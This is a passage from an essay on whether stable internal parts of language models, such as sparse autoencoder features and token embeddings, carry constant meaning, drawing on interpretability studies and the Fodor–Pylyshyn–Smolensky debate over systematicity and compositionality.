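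In this example, the model's own activation for "short" hasn't changed. Its first number is still 1, as it is for any other word starting with S, so a probe for that property would detect it. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison as a way to find absorption. A gap in a feature's coverage may therefore be a fault in the SAE, and the model itself may represent the property more consistently than the feature does.

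### Coffee and coffins

A feature may also respond consistently but have the wrong label. Ronge and colleagues tested published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and another model had written the labels automatically. In their first, successful test, a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they raised its strength, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

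A feature in layer 29 had a similar label, "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". The model normally completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with "coffin", but when the researchers strongly suppressed the feature, the model used other words, such as "casket". So what activated the feature was consistent with what it affected, but both involved a string of letters rather than coffee. Similarly, a feature with a label about Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

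Other features depended on context in ways their labels did not suggest. One labeled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, responded to words that followed "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" on its own. Another, labeled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, for example "coffee and its cultural significance". For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label particularly well, then compared how strongly all five features responded to those terms. The feature whose label matched the list responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

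A feature's effect could depend on how much the researchers changed its strength. A slight increase in a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. Doubling that increase produced text about tennis.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so these results don't show how common such failures are. They also note that a mismatch may come from the automatic label, the feature itself or the steering. The mismatch for the "coff" feature looks like a labelling error, since the feature's behaviour has a simple description. The five coffee features are harder to explain as labelling errors, because it isn't clear that better labels would separate them.

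An SAE's loss treats each activation separately, so shuffling the activations from a text would leave the total loss unchanged. Training therefore gives the SAE no information about how a concept develops over a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues (2025) criticize SAEs for assuming that meanings stay fixed over a sequence. If a feature's role changed during a long conversation, as the role of Gemma's factuality direction may have, the feature would still have the same direction and label.

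### New seeds and new sizes

Premise 2 of the argument from stability is that an item recurs because of what training put into the model's weights. SAE features raise a difficulty that token embeddings don't, because a feature's direction is in the weights of the SAE, a second network trained separately. If the feature belongs to the model, another SAE trained on the same activations should recover it.

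Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same data often produces different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 features for a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several kinds of SAE, and features varied more with TopK than with the older L1 penalty. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

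Changing the size of an SAE also changes its features. Ronge and colleagues mention a San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE that corresponds to two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued from such cases that features are not canonical units of analysis. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Leask and colleagues showed that features vary with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged.

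A defender of the argument could accept the San Francisco case, because a map of a whole country and a map of its provinces can both be accurate. Disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is a more serious problem, because those SAEs have the same size, data and training procedure.

### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and its own seed. They took one SAE and checked, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least .7 with it:

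reappearance rate = number of SAEs with a match / 95

A feature with a match in 76 of the other SAEs has a rate of .8. The average rate was about .75. Most features had matches in either nearly every run or almost none, so Gerasimov and colleagues called features with a rate of at least .95 stable and those with a rate of at most .05 unstable.

They then removed features from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. To make the comparison fairer, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing stable features still worsened the predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also used the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (38.9% versus 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% versus 32.0%). The features that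 recur across training runs therefore tend to matter more to the model's predictions, and they are less often about fragments of spelling.

The unstable features are more than noise. Their directions take up fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the region they occupy is much the same from one seed to the next. The invented example with three concepts shows how features can change while the region stays the same. The directions for coffee, tennis and the weather have a cosine of only .5 with their nearest neighbours in the rotated dictionary, so no feature in one dictionary has a match in the other, but both dictionaries cover the same plane and either can rebuild any activation in it. When the model represented one concept at a time, the penalty was lower for the first dictionary. If activations were spread evenly around the plane, the penalty would be the same for both,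 and which one the SAE learned could depend on its starting weights.

In such a case, the plane recurs across seeds, but the individual directions within it, and any labels researchers give them, depend on the training run.

Barez and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability. If a model's activations really are sums of a few hidden features, an SAE is guaranteed to recover them only under certain conditions, including that the features' directions are close enough to perpendicular. When many directions are similar, different combinations can produce the same activation. Barez and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in large language models.

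### More data, more active features

Two studies from late 2026 show how much the share of stable features depends on the researcher's choices. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features become stable. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but in one kind of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% matched.

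Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow, under several conditions, including that the best possible dictionary is unique. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data alone won't determine which one an SAE learns.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied k, the number of features that can be active for one token. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, a very small open model, using three seeds for each value of k. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs.

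| Study | Model | Comparison | Share of features that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Different seeds | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Three seeds, k = 64 | 64.2% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Three seeds, k = 128 | 55.7% |
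| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Three seeds, k = 256 | 3.4% |

The studies used different standards for a match, so rows can be compared only within a study. Lim and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find. Most features at k = 256 were rarely or never active, but this doesn't explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the others were stable.

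If a region of activation space contains many similar directions, matching features by direction might pair a feature with a close neighbour in another SAE that responds to something else. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing which tokens the features were active on. At k = 64 and k = 128, the median correlation between a stable feature and its best match was .90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most .03. At least in these SAEs, a feature that has a close match in direction in another SAE usually responds to the same things as that match.

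Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more stable across training runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. One of their explanations is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every training run has to represent, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

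### SAEs with random parts

Even a good label and a clear effect may not show that an SAE has discovered the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as features do in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

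Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs with random parts. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder's vectors stayed random, so chance largely decided which texts activated each feature.

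The tests covered reconstruction, labels, probing and editing. In the label test, one model described a feature from examples, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it, where guessing would give a score of .5. The editing test swapped feature strengths between "Paris" and, for example, "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. These are the study's headline figures:

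| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | .85 | .79 |
| Accuracy of labels | .90 | .87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | .72 | .69 |
| Editing a fact | .72 | .73 |

The SAEs that could move their directions a little did best, although those directions stayed near their random starting values. SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse on some tests. For example, they explained only 58% of the variance. In both versions, the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests. But it does mean that a feature with a sensible label and a suitable effect on the output may be one of many that would have done about as well.

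### Language models with random weights

The most direct test of premise 2 is to remove what the language model learned while keeping the SAE method the same. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations, and used another model to label a sample of the features and test the labels. If good labels depended on what the language model had learned, the randomised models' features should have scored much worse.

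In the larger models, trained and randomised versions had similar scores. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference with their one-layer model. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so "bank" had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

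This control suggests that the good labels come from regularities in the text and from giving each token its own row in the embedding matrix. A randomised model still starts from the same vector whenever a token occurs, and its layers scramble that vector without erasing all information about the token. An SAE can then learn a feature for the token, which a labelling model can easily describe. The feature is stable across prompts and responds to one sort of text, even though the language model has learned nothing.

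Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. They used entropy, where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy H is 0 if only one token activates the feature and 2 if four tokens share the activation equally. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, so features there were less likely to be about a single token. It stayed low in the randomised models. High entropy doesn't guarantee an abstract feature, since the control with fresh random vectors had the highest entropy. But together with good labels, it is evidence that the trained models had abstract features that the randomised models lacked.

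An SAE feature's recurrence across prompts therefore can't support premise 2 by itself. Its reappearance when the SAE is retrained with a new seed helps rule out an accident of the SAE's training, but doesn't show that the language model's training produced it. Several SAEs trained on the same randomised model would probably learn many of the same single-token features. A feature would be better evidence for the premise if it reappeared with new seeds, had no counterpart in a randomised copy of the model, and changed the model's predictions in a consistent way.

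The two coffee features from Llama would give different results on the second of these conditions. A randomised model could easily have a feature for the token "coff", although suppressing it would not change "coffin" to "casket". But nothing in random weights would make "coffee" and its Japanese equivalent produce similar activations, so the layer 18 feature that responds to both probably depends on what Llama learned. Ronge and colleagues used one published set of SAEs, so it isn't known whether training with another seed would produce that feature again.

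## Semantic contribution: does the same part do the same job in every sentence?

If Llama's layer 18 coffee feature kept appearing in further training runs, that would support premise 2 but not premise 3, which requires an item to make the same semantic contribution wherever it occurs. A feature that is active on both "a cup of coffee" and "a coffee plantation" may contribute differently to the two phrases. Cognitive scientists debated nearly this example in 1988, in a dispute over whether the parts of a neural network's state can have constant meanings at all.

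### Why something should stay constant

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity. A tourist who memorises a phrase book lacks it, because he can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

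People who understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The sentences have the same parts, but this explains the ability only if the parts also mean the same in both. If "loves" meant one thing after "John" and another after "the girl", understanding one sentence would not help with the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore hold that a word has to make "approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression in which it occurs". They call this the principle of compositionality.

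Simple inferences provide further support for the view that a word means the same thing in different sentences. Anything that is a brown cow is brown, and that follows only if "brown" means the same thing before a noun as it does after "is". If it meant "dead" after "is", the inference would fail for a living brown cow. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket".

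Fodor and Pylyshyn also suspect that people overestimate how much the meanings of ordinary words vary between contexts. On their account, "good" always means roughly "answers to the relevant interest in such things", even though it seems to mean something different in "good book", "good rest" and "good fight". A good book is good to read, and a good rest leaves you refreshed. You can know that a good flurg is one that answers to the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

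People use sentences to express thoughts, so Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to thoughts. The mental representation of John loving the girl must have the same parts as the representation of the girl loving John, and the parts must mean the same in both. They thought neural networks did not guarantee this. A network might have one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the loved". The labels share the word "John", but nothing in the network has to connect the units, so the network could easily have one without the other. In their view, a network could explain systematic thought only by implementing a more traditional system of symbols.

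Their reasoning gives premise 3 some support that doesn't depend on measuring vectors. A current language model handles both sentences about John easily, and if systematic understanding requires constant parts, the model must have some. But the argument doesn't show which parts these are. They might be token embeddings, directions, features, or something nobody has looked for yet.

### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

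Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the other side of the dispute, denied that the parts have to be exactly constant. He imagined a network that represents a cup with coffee by activating units for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor", "brown liquid contacting porcelain" and "upright container with a handle". Subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee leaves a representation of coffee as it is in a cup, because the remaining features include "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Starting from "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee" would leave a different representation of coffee each time.

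According to Smolensky, the various coffee vectors have a family resemblance, and what they share explains why the network treats them alike. He said they differ from traditional symbols in that each vector contains its own context, whereas the context of a written word is the other words around it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that resemblance isn't enough for reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises. If it stood for two merely similar relations, the conclusion might not follow. Requiring both relations to be transitive isn't enough either. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

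The two sides are closer than they seem, because different vectors can have exactly the same effect on a later calculation. Suppose a network records whether something is a hot liquid, is brown, touches porcelain and smells roasted. It might represent coffee in a cup as (1, 1, 1, 1) and ground coffee in a can as (0, 1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between these vectors is only about .71. But if the next layer takes the dot product of each with (0, 1, 0, 1), the result is 2 for both, so coffee makes the same contribution to that calculation in a cup and in a can.

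Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the shared part is then the kind of constant constituent they had asked for. But there may not always be a shared part. Unpicked coffee on a tree is not hot, brown, roasted or near porcelain, so its representation with these four features would be (0, 0, 0, 0). Representations can also overlap in pairs without one part common to all of them, as members of a family can resemble one another in pairs without all sharing a trait. Whether a real model has a constant part for coffee therefore depends on which contexts one includes.

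### Parts that can be recovered but are not there

Smolensky also proposed the tensor product representation, a way to build vectors from constant parts. Each item and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every number in an item's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a grid, and adding up the grids for all the item-role pairs gives the full representation.

Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). "John loves the girl" becomes:

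| | | |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as loved one | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

Taking the dot product of each pair in the sum with (1, 1) and halving it gives the lover's vector. The results are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which make up John's vector, (1, 2). "The girl loves John" is stored as the pairs (4, 2) and (3, −1), and the same procedure with (1, −1) gives the loved one's vector, which is again (1, 2). So John contributes the same vector to both sentences, although the network stores only the sums, in which his vector isn't visible.

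Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued against Smolensky that a network that can't account for systematicity is no basis for a theory of the mind, and that one that accounts for it through processes that respond to the parts of a representation only implements the traditional theory. They argued that Smolensky avoids the second problem but not the first. The word "John" is present whenever someone writes "John loves the girl", but John's vector need not be present when a network is in the summed state that represents the sentence. A vector that isn't present can't cause anything, so it can't explain why the network is systematic.

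Hadley points out that Fodor and McLaughlin's argument relies on a general principle of nomological necessity. Roughly, it isn't enough that a network can be systematic, because its being systematic has to follow as a matter of law from the theory. He adds that if they are right, other existing networks would probably fail too. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails but that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample and others like it. Smolensky later announced that vectors encoding grammatical trees had solved the problem in principle, but Fodor (1997) rejected that solution too, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

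The demand for a law matters less for a trained model. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted to know whether being a network explains being systematic. It clearly doesn't, since a network with random weights isn't systematic at all. The argument from stability is about one particular set of weights. If those weights make later layers respond to John's vector in the same way whether he is the lover or the loved one, the vector makes a constant contribution in that model, even if other networks work differently.

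Researchers can also test whether a recoverable part has effects. They could change the sums to what they would be with Ben's vector in place of John's, then see whether the model answers that Ben loves the girl. If this worked in both roles, it would be hard to argue that the part has no effect.

McCoy (2025) presents the hypothesis that trained networks learn tensor product representations without being designed to. To test it, researchers train a tensor product representation to approximate the network's vectors. A word's vector in this approximation is the same in every sentence and role, so the quality of the fit indicates how far constant parts can account for the network's states. Researchers still need a causal test if the fit is good, because the network may not use the parts from which its vectors can be rebuilt.

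### Painted leaves

Philosophers of language have a parallel dispute about words, and many think the variation goes well beyond idioms. A standard example, from Charles Travis, is a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. "The leaves are green" seems true if you say it to a photographer who wants something green for the background. The same sentence about the same plant seems false if you say it to a botanist who needs green leaves for a study.

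Context can affect what a word contributes in two ways. In saturation, the context must fill a slot in the word's meaning, such as the speaker for "I". In modulation, the context changes a meaning that was already complete. Grindrod uses François Recanati's distinction between the two to sort the main positions.

| View | Standing meaning of "green" | What context does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalism | One that can be part of what the sentence literally states | It leaves the literal content alone, though a speaker may get something else across |
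| Indexicalism | One that may include hidden slots | It fills the slots and does nothing more |
| Contextualism | One that can sometimes be part of what a speaker states | It may also modulate the meaning |
| Radical contextualism | One that is never in the right form to be part of what a speaker states | It always has to produce something that is |
| Meaning eliminativism | None | The hearer works out the meaning afresh each time |

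A minimalist has to pick one literal content for the sentence about the leaves, so either the photographer or the botanist will understand more than that literal content. Minimalists accept this because they don't think a theory of literal meaning has to capture everything speakers communicate. An indexicalist might propose that "green" has a slot for the part of a thing that has to be green, such as its surface. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat "good" similarly, giving it a slot for an interest.

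Eliminativism has had defenders in psychology as well as philosophy. In one version, hearers remember earlier uses of a word and consult those memories when they meet it again. In another, from the philosopher Agustín Rayo, each word comes with a "grab-bag" of memories, mental images and pieces of general knowledge.

A minimalist can accept premise 3 for most words. An indexicalist can accept it too, if a constant rule with a slot for context to fill counts as a constant contribution, as Kaplan's rule for "I" suggests. Modulation is the main threat to the premise, because a word's meaning doesn't settle how context will change that meaning.

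### Grindrod's transformer theory

All leading language models are transformers, a design built around attention. Grindrod asks which theory of meaning transformers implement and concludes that it is a new one. He first argues that transformers are contextualist. Attention is practically certain to change every token's vector, and the token embedding needs no special mark to permit this, so he takes the change to be modulation and rules out indexicalism.

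He then considers whether transformers are eliminativist. A token embedding reflects how people used a word in the training text, which makes it a little like a store of memories of past uses. But he takes the embedding to be a meaning because it is the same kind of thing as the contextual vectors. The two also have the same format, so he rejects radical contextualism too. The resulting view combines a standing meaning, as minimalists want, with almost constant modulation.

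Having the same format doesn't show much by itself, since a random vector of 768 numbers has the same format as a contextual vector from BERT. Grindrod therefore adds evidence about what the embeddings contain. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses" (cosine .68), "dog" (.43), "cattle" (.38) and "bike" (.35). In Google's multilingual mT5 models, a word's nearest neighbours are often its translations, though another family of multilingual models keeps different writing systems apart. Researchers have also replaced a transformer's token embeddings with vectors from Word2vec, an older system with one vector per word, and found no loss of accuracy in classifying documents. That task may not be very demanding, since one can often tell what a document is about without knowing exactly what each word means.

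A result about idioms is more relevant because it uses the token embedding as a baseline. In 2022 Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that a word departs further from its usual meaning in an idiom than in a literal phrase, so its contextual vector should be further from its token embedding. Grindrod reports that token embeddings helped predict which uses were idiomatic. We would expect this if the token embedding of "bucket" were something like the word's usual meaning, which it doesn't have in "kicked the bucket".

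### Do contextual vectors interpret sentences?

All of this depends on Grindrod's stated assumption that transformers interpret sentences and that the interpretation is in the contextual vectors. The second part of this assumption has at least three problems.

The assumption fits models like BERT better than current decoder-only models, in which later words can't affect the vectors for earlier ones. If the prompt mentions the paint only in the next sentence, the vectors for "The leaves are green" will be the same as if it had never mentioned the paint. The model may still understand the whole passage, but that understanding must be in the vectors for later tokens, so it is less clear that each word's own vector represents what that word means on this occasion.

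A vector can also change without a change in meaning. Grindrod notes that an irrelevant earlier sentence changes the vectors for "Birds fly", and concludes that transformers don't provide an obvious constant sentence meaning of the kind minimalists need. But this also weakens his case for constant modulation, because if irrelevant sentences can change the vectors, then attention always changing a vector doesn't show that it always changes a meaning. Some of the change may record the word's position, its grammatical role or what is likely to come next. Before calling a change modulation, one would have to separate the part that affects meaning from the rest.

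The architecture doesn't rule out slots either. The model computes a token's query from its current vector, which at the first layer comes from the token embedding, so the embedding can determine which keys score highly. For example, an attention head might use the second number of each token embedding as the query. If "he" is (1, 4) and "stone" is (3, 0), their queries are 4 and 0. Say there are two earlier tokens, "Stokes" with the key 1 and "party" with the key 0. For "he", the scores are 4 and 0, which softmax turns into shares of .98 and .02. For "stone", both scores are 0, so the shares are .5 each.

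In this example, "he" has something much like a slot for a person, which the context fills with Stokes. "Stone" has no such slot, but attention still changes its vector by mixing in an average of the surrounding context. The architecture permits unlimited modulation but doesn't require it, so a real transformer may use saturation for some words and modulation for others. We could find out which only by examining its trained weights.

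Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret language, but he suggests that even if they don't, scientists could study them as models of systems that do, much as economists study simplified markets. This would show how a certain theory of meaning could work. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. A machine that worked as radical contextualists describe and could still hold a conversation would be a reason to doubt their claim.

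The fallback view that transformers are only models of interpretation makes sense for the philosophy of language, but the argument from stability works only if their vectors have content. A model of an economy doesn't contain any money, and the vectors in a model of interpretation likewise need not have any content. The constancy of the token embedding would then be no evidence that the weights fix a meaning.

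### Are word meanings made of features?

SAE features offer a different way to defend premise 3. A word's contribution may vary because the word is a changing mixture of constant parts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, also by Grindrod, calls this the feature composition view. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the layers might remove features for "ferocious", "dangerous" and "large" from the vector for "lion" and add features for "cuddly" and "soft". "Lion" would then mean something different from usual, but the feature for "soft" would keep its usual meaning.

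One argument for this view is that an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up features, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod answers with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns of equal width. Many columns will be identical, so the same column could be used to rebuild many different words. Those words share a column because of the font, the layout and the cuts, not because of what they mean.

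Unlike the columns, many features do at least respond to recognisable kinds of text. Grindrod counts this in favour of the view, but the support is weaker than it looks, because SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also yield features with good labels.

The idea that word meanings have simpler meanings as parts is much older than SAEs. Fodor defended a version of it with Jerrold Katz in 1963 and later spent much of his career attacking it. One of his complaints was that only a few words, like "bachelor" and "vixen", have satisfactory definitions. Grindrod thinks SAE features might help, because a feature can be present to some degree, whereas the older theories only allowed a part to be present or absent.

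He finds another of Fodor's objections, the residuum problem, harder to answer. If a meaning consists of several parts, removing one should leave another possible meaning. "Red" presumably has "colour" as a part, since whatever is red is coloured. Removing "colour" should leave whatever distinguishes red from the other colours. But it is hard to see how anything could have that distinguishing feature without being a colour. So the remainder already means "red" by itself, and "colour" was never needed as a part.

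The problem is worse because features vary in strength. If "king" contains a feature for "royal", it should be possible to halve that feature's strength, but nobody knows what it would mean for a king to be half as royal. A defender could suggest that the strength stands for something else, such as how relevant royalty is to the sentence. That would make sense of the halved feature, but the strength would then no longer be an amount of meaning.

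The problem is easy to miss in vector arithmetic, because subtracting one vector from another always produces a vector. If "red" is (3, 1) and "colour" is (3, 0), the difference is (0, 1), but this doesn't establish that (0, 1) has a meaning.

### "Growing" in *Moby Dick*

Grindrod also looks at which features are active on the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from near the start of *Moby Dick*. A tool from Bricken and colleagues shows how the features of their one-layer model respond to this text, and only four are noticeably active on "growing". The percentages give each feature's strength relative to its own maximum, so they aren't shares of a total.

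| Feature | Strength | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45.44% | "Grow" and its other forms |
| 3962 | 15.02% | Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" |
| 3139 | 12.43% | Words ending in "-ing" |
| 3663 | 8.29% | Verbs connected with the human body |

From the four features, we can learn that "growing" is a form of "grow", that it ends in "-ing", that the narrator is talking about himself, and that the sentence goes on to mention his mouth. But they don't break the meaning of "grow" down into anything simpler. The strongest feature is more or less the word "grow" itself, so the others add little. The feature for "-ing" concerns the form of the word, and the one for "myself" seems to have as much to do with what the model will predict next as with what "growing" means.

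Grindrod chose this example because few features were active, which should have favoured the composition view. Most cases have more active features, and some are hard to connect with the word's meaning. The model is also tiny, but 25 randomly chosen features from the larger Gemma-2-2b don't look any more basic. They include salt, roofing materials, air conditioning systems, video compression standards and the keyword "namespace" in computer code.

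Larger SAEs may be even less suited to the task. Suppose a small SAE has five features, for "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and needs two of them to reconstruct an activation for a blue square. A larger one can have six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and needs only one. SAE training favours having few active features, so it favours the larger dictionary. But the features for "blue square" and "blue circle" no longer share a part that stands for blue. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw the same problem in a network with separate units for John as the lover and John as the loved. Even if every feature were stable, the dictionary would not explain why a model that understands "blue square" also understands "blue circle".

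Matryoshka SAEs are designed to counteract this. They sort features into groups and train some of the groups to rebuild activations without the rest, which pushes those groups towards more general features. In a sample that Grindrod examined, the most general group included features for forms of the verb "to be" and for mathematical notation. These are general, but they aren't plausible ingredients of many other words' meanings.

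He concludes that features are better seen as meaningful units on the same level as words. If so, they give premise 3 little support. On the composition view, the meanings of words shift with context but are composed of constant parts. If a feature is more like another word, its contribution might shift with context too.

### Meaning as use in the network

Some interpretability researchers think that a feature can do different jobs in different sentences. Borrowing an idea from Wittgenstein, they hold that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and they see no general reason for that use to be the same everywhere. If they are right, a researcher can't find out what a feature means by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, and the count may not correspond to anything in its input or output. If a language model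 has features like this count, researchers can understand them only by finding out what the rest of the calculation does with them.

Small Pythia models provide a less speculative case. To continue "The keys that the man dropped", a model has to retain the information that "keys" is plural to predict "are" rather than "is". SAEs trained on these models contain features that seem to carry this information across the clause. But judging by the examples that activate them most strongly across a whole dataset, many of these features seem to be about something narrower. A label based on those examples, say "names of household objects", would miss what the feature does in the sentence about the keys.

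The case shows that a label can accurately describe a feature's strongest activations and still be a bad guide to how the model uses the feature. It doesn't prove that the feature's meaning changes, because the feature might stand for plural household objects throughout, with some later calculations using only the fact that they are plural.

A defender of premise 3 can accept that meaning is use and argue that a feature with the same use in every prompt would therefore have the same meaning in every prompt. Whether features do have the same use would then be a question for experiments on what they do in later layers of the network.

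"The same use" can't simply mean "the same effect on the output", however. Suppose that removing a plural feature from "keys" lowers ln [P(are) / P(is)] by 2, which makes "are" about 7.4 times less probable relative to "is". These invented results would be just what one should hope for:

| Text so far | Change when the feature is removed |
|---|---|
| The keys | −2 |
| The keys that the man dropped | −2 |
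| The man who dropped the keys | 0 |

In the last row the subject is "man", so the number of keys shouldn't affect the verb. A feature that had the same effect there as in the first two rows would cause a grammatical mistake. The constant across the rows is the rule that the noun's number affects the verb if the noun is the subject. Similarly, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, "good" makes the same contribution to "good book" and "good fight", although the results are very different.

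But once rules are allowed, constant use risks becoming trivial. Because the weights don't change, the later layers always apply the same function to the feature and the rest of the prompt. That function correctly gives the feature's effect in every case, and it would do so even in a network with random weights. This resembles Block's problem for Fodor, where even a scratch on a rock had a function from contexts to contents. Constant use is evidence only if someone can state the rule briefly and in advance, and the rule correctly predicts the feature's effects in kinds of prompt that weren't used to find it.

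### What would show a constant use

Existing results are mixed. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* reports that researchers traced a model's response to "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" and found that the model activated features for capitals and for states, then one for Texas, which made "Austin" more likely. The Texas feature seems to make its own contribution in combination with the others. If it makes the same contribution in every sentence, replacing it with a feature for California should produce "Sacramento" here and the correct changes in sentences about governors, borders and the largest city.

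By contrast, the direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" on questions about chakras pushed it towards "no" after a long conversation. No known short rule predicts this reversal. Llama's tennis feature produced tennis only when its strength was increased enough, so a rule for it would have to mention the feature's strength as well as its subject.

Steering is an imperfect way to study use. Grindrod points out that it usually pushes a feature beyond its normal range and often makes the model produce nonsense. A part's behaviour under these conditions may be poor evidence of what it does in ordinary sentences. It would be better to remove a feature where it is naturally active, or to swap activations between two ordinary sentences, so that strengths stay within their usual range. The sentences should also come from contexts that could plausibly change the feature's role, including long conversations,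 stories and quotations.

Even then, a rule about words might predict the results as well as a rule about meaning. An experimenter could test the plural feature on more than the verb. If the feature stands for there being several keys, it should also affect whether the model later writes "they" or "it", and how it answers when asked whether one hook would be enough for all the keys. A feature that only makes "are" more likely would change the verb but not the pronoun or the answer about the hook.

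The inference about turtles and Ferraris suggests a stricter test. An experimenter could tell a model that blickets are slower than daxes and that daxes are slower than wugs, using made-up nouns so that it can't answer from memory, and then swap the activations for "slower than" between the two premises. If both sets of activations contribute the same relation, the model should still conclude that blickets are slower than wugs. Replacing one set with the activations for "furrier than" should block that conclusion. The experimenter could also reword one premise as "wugs can always outrun daxes" and adjust the activations for the reversed order. If the swap still works, the shared contribution is not tied to the words "slower than".

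## Statistical regularity or representation?

Suppose the swap works even with the reworded premise, so part of the model contributes the same relation however the prompt phrases it. A critic can still call that part a statistical regularity, since the model learned everything from patterns in text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against one form of this reply, which they call the redescription fallacy. It infers that a model only predicts tokens because training rewards it for predicting them. The inference fails because a training objective doesn't fully describe what training produces.

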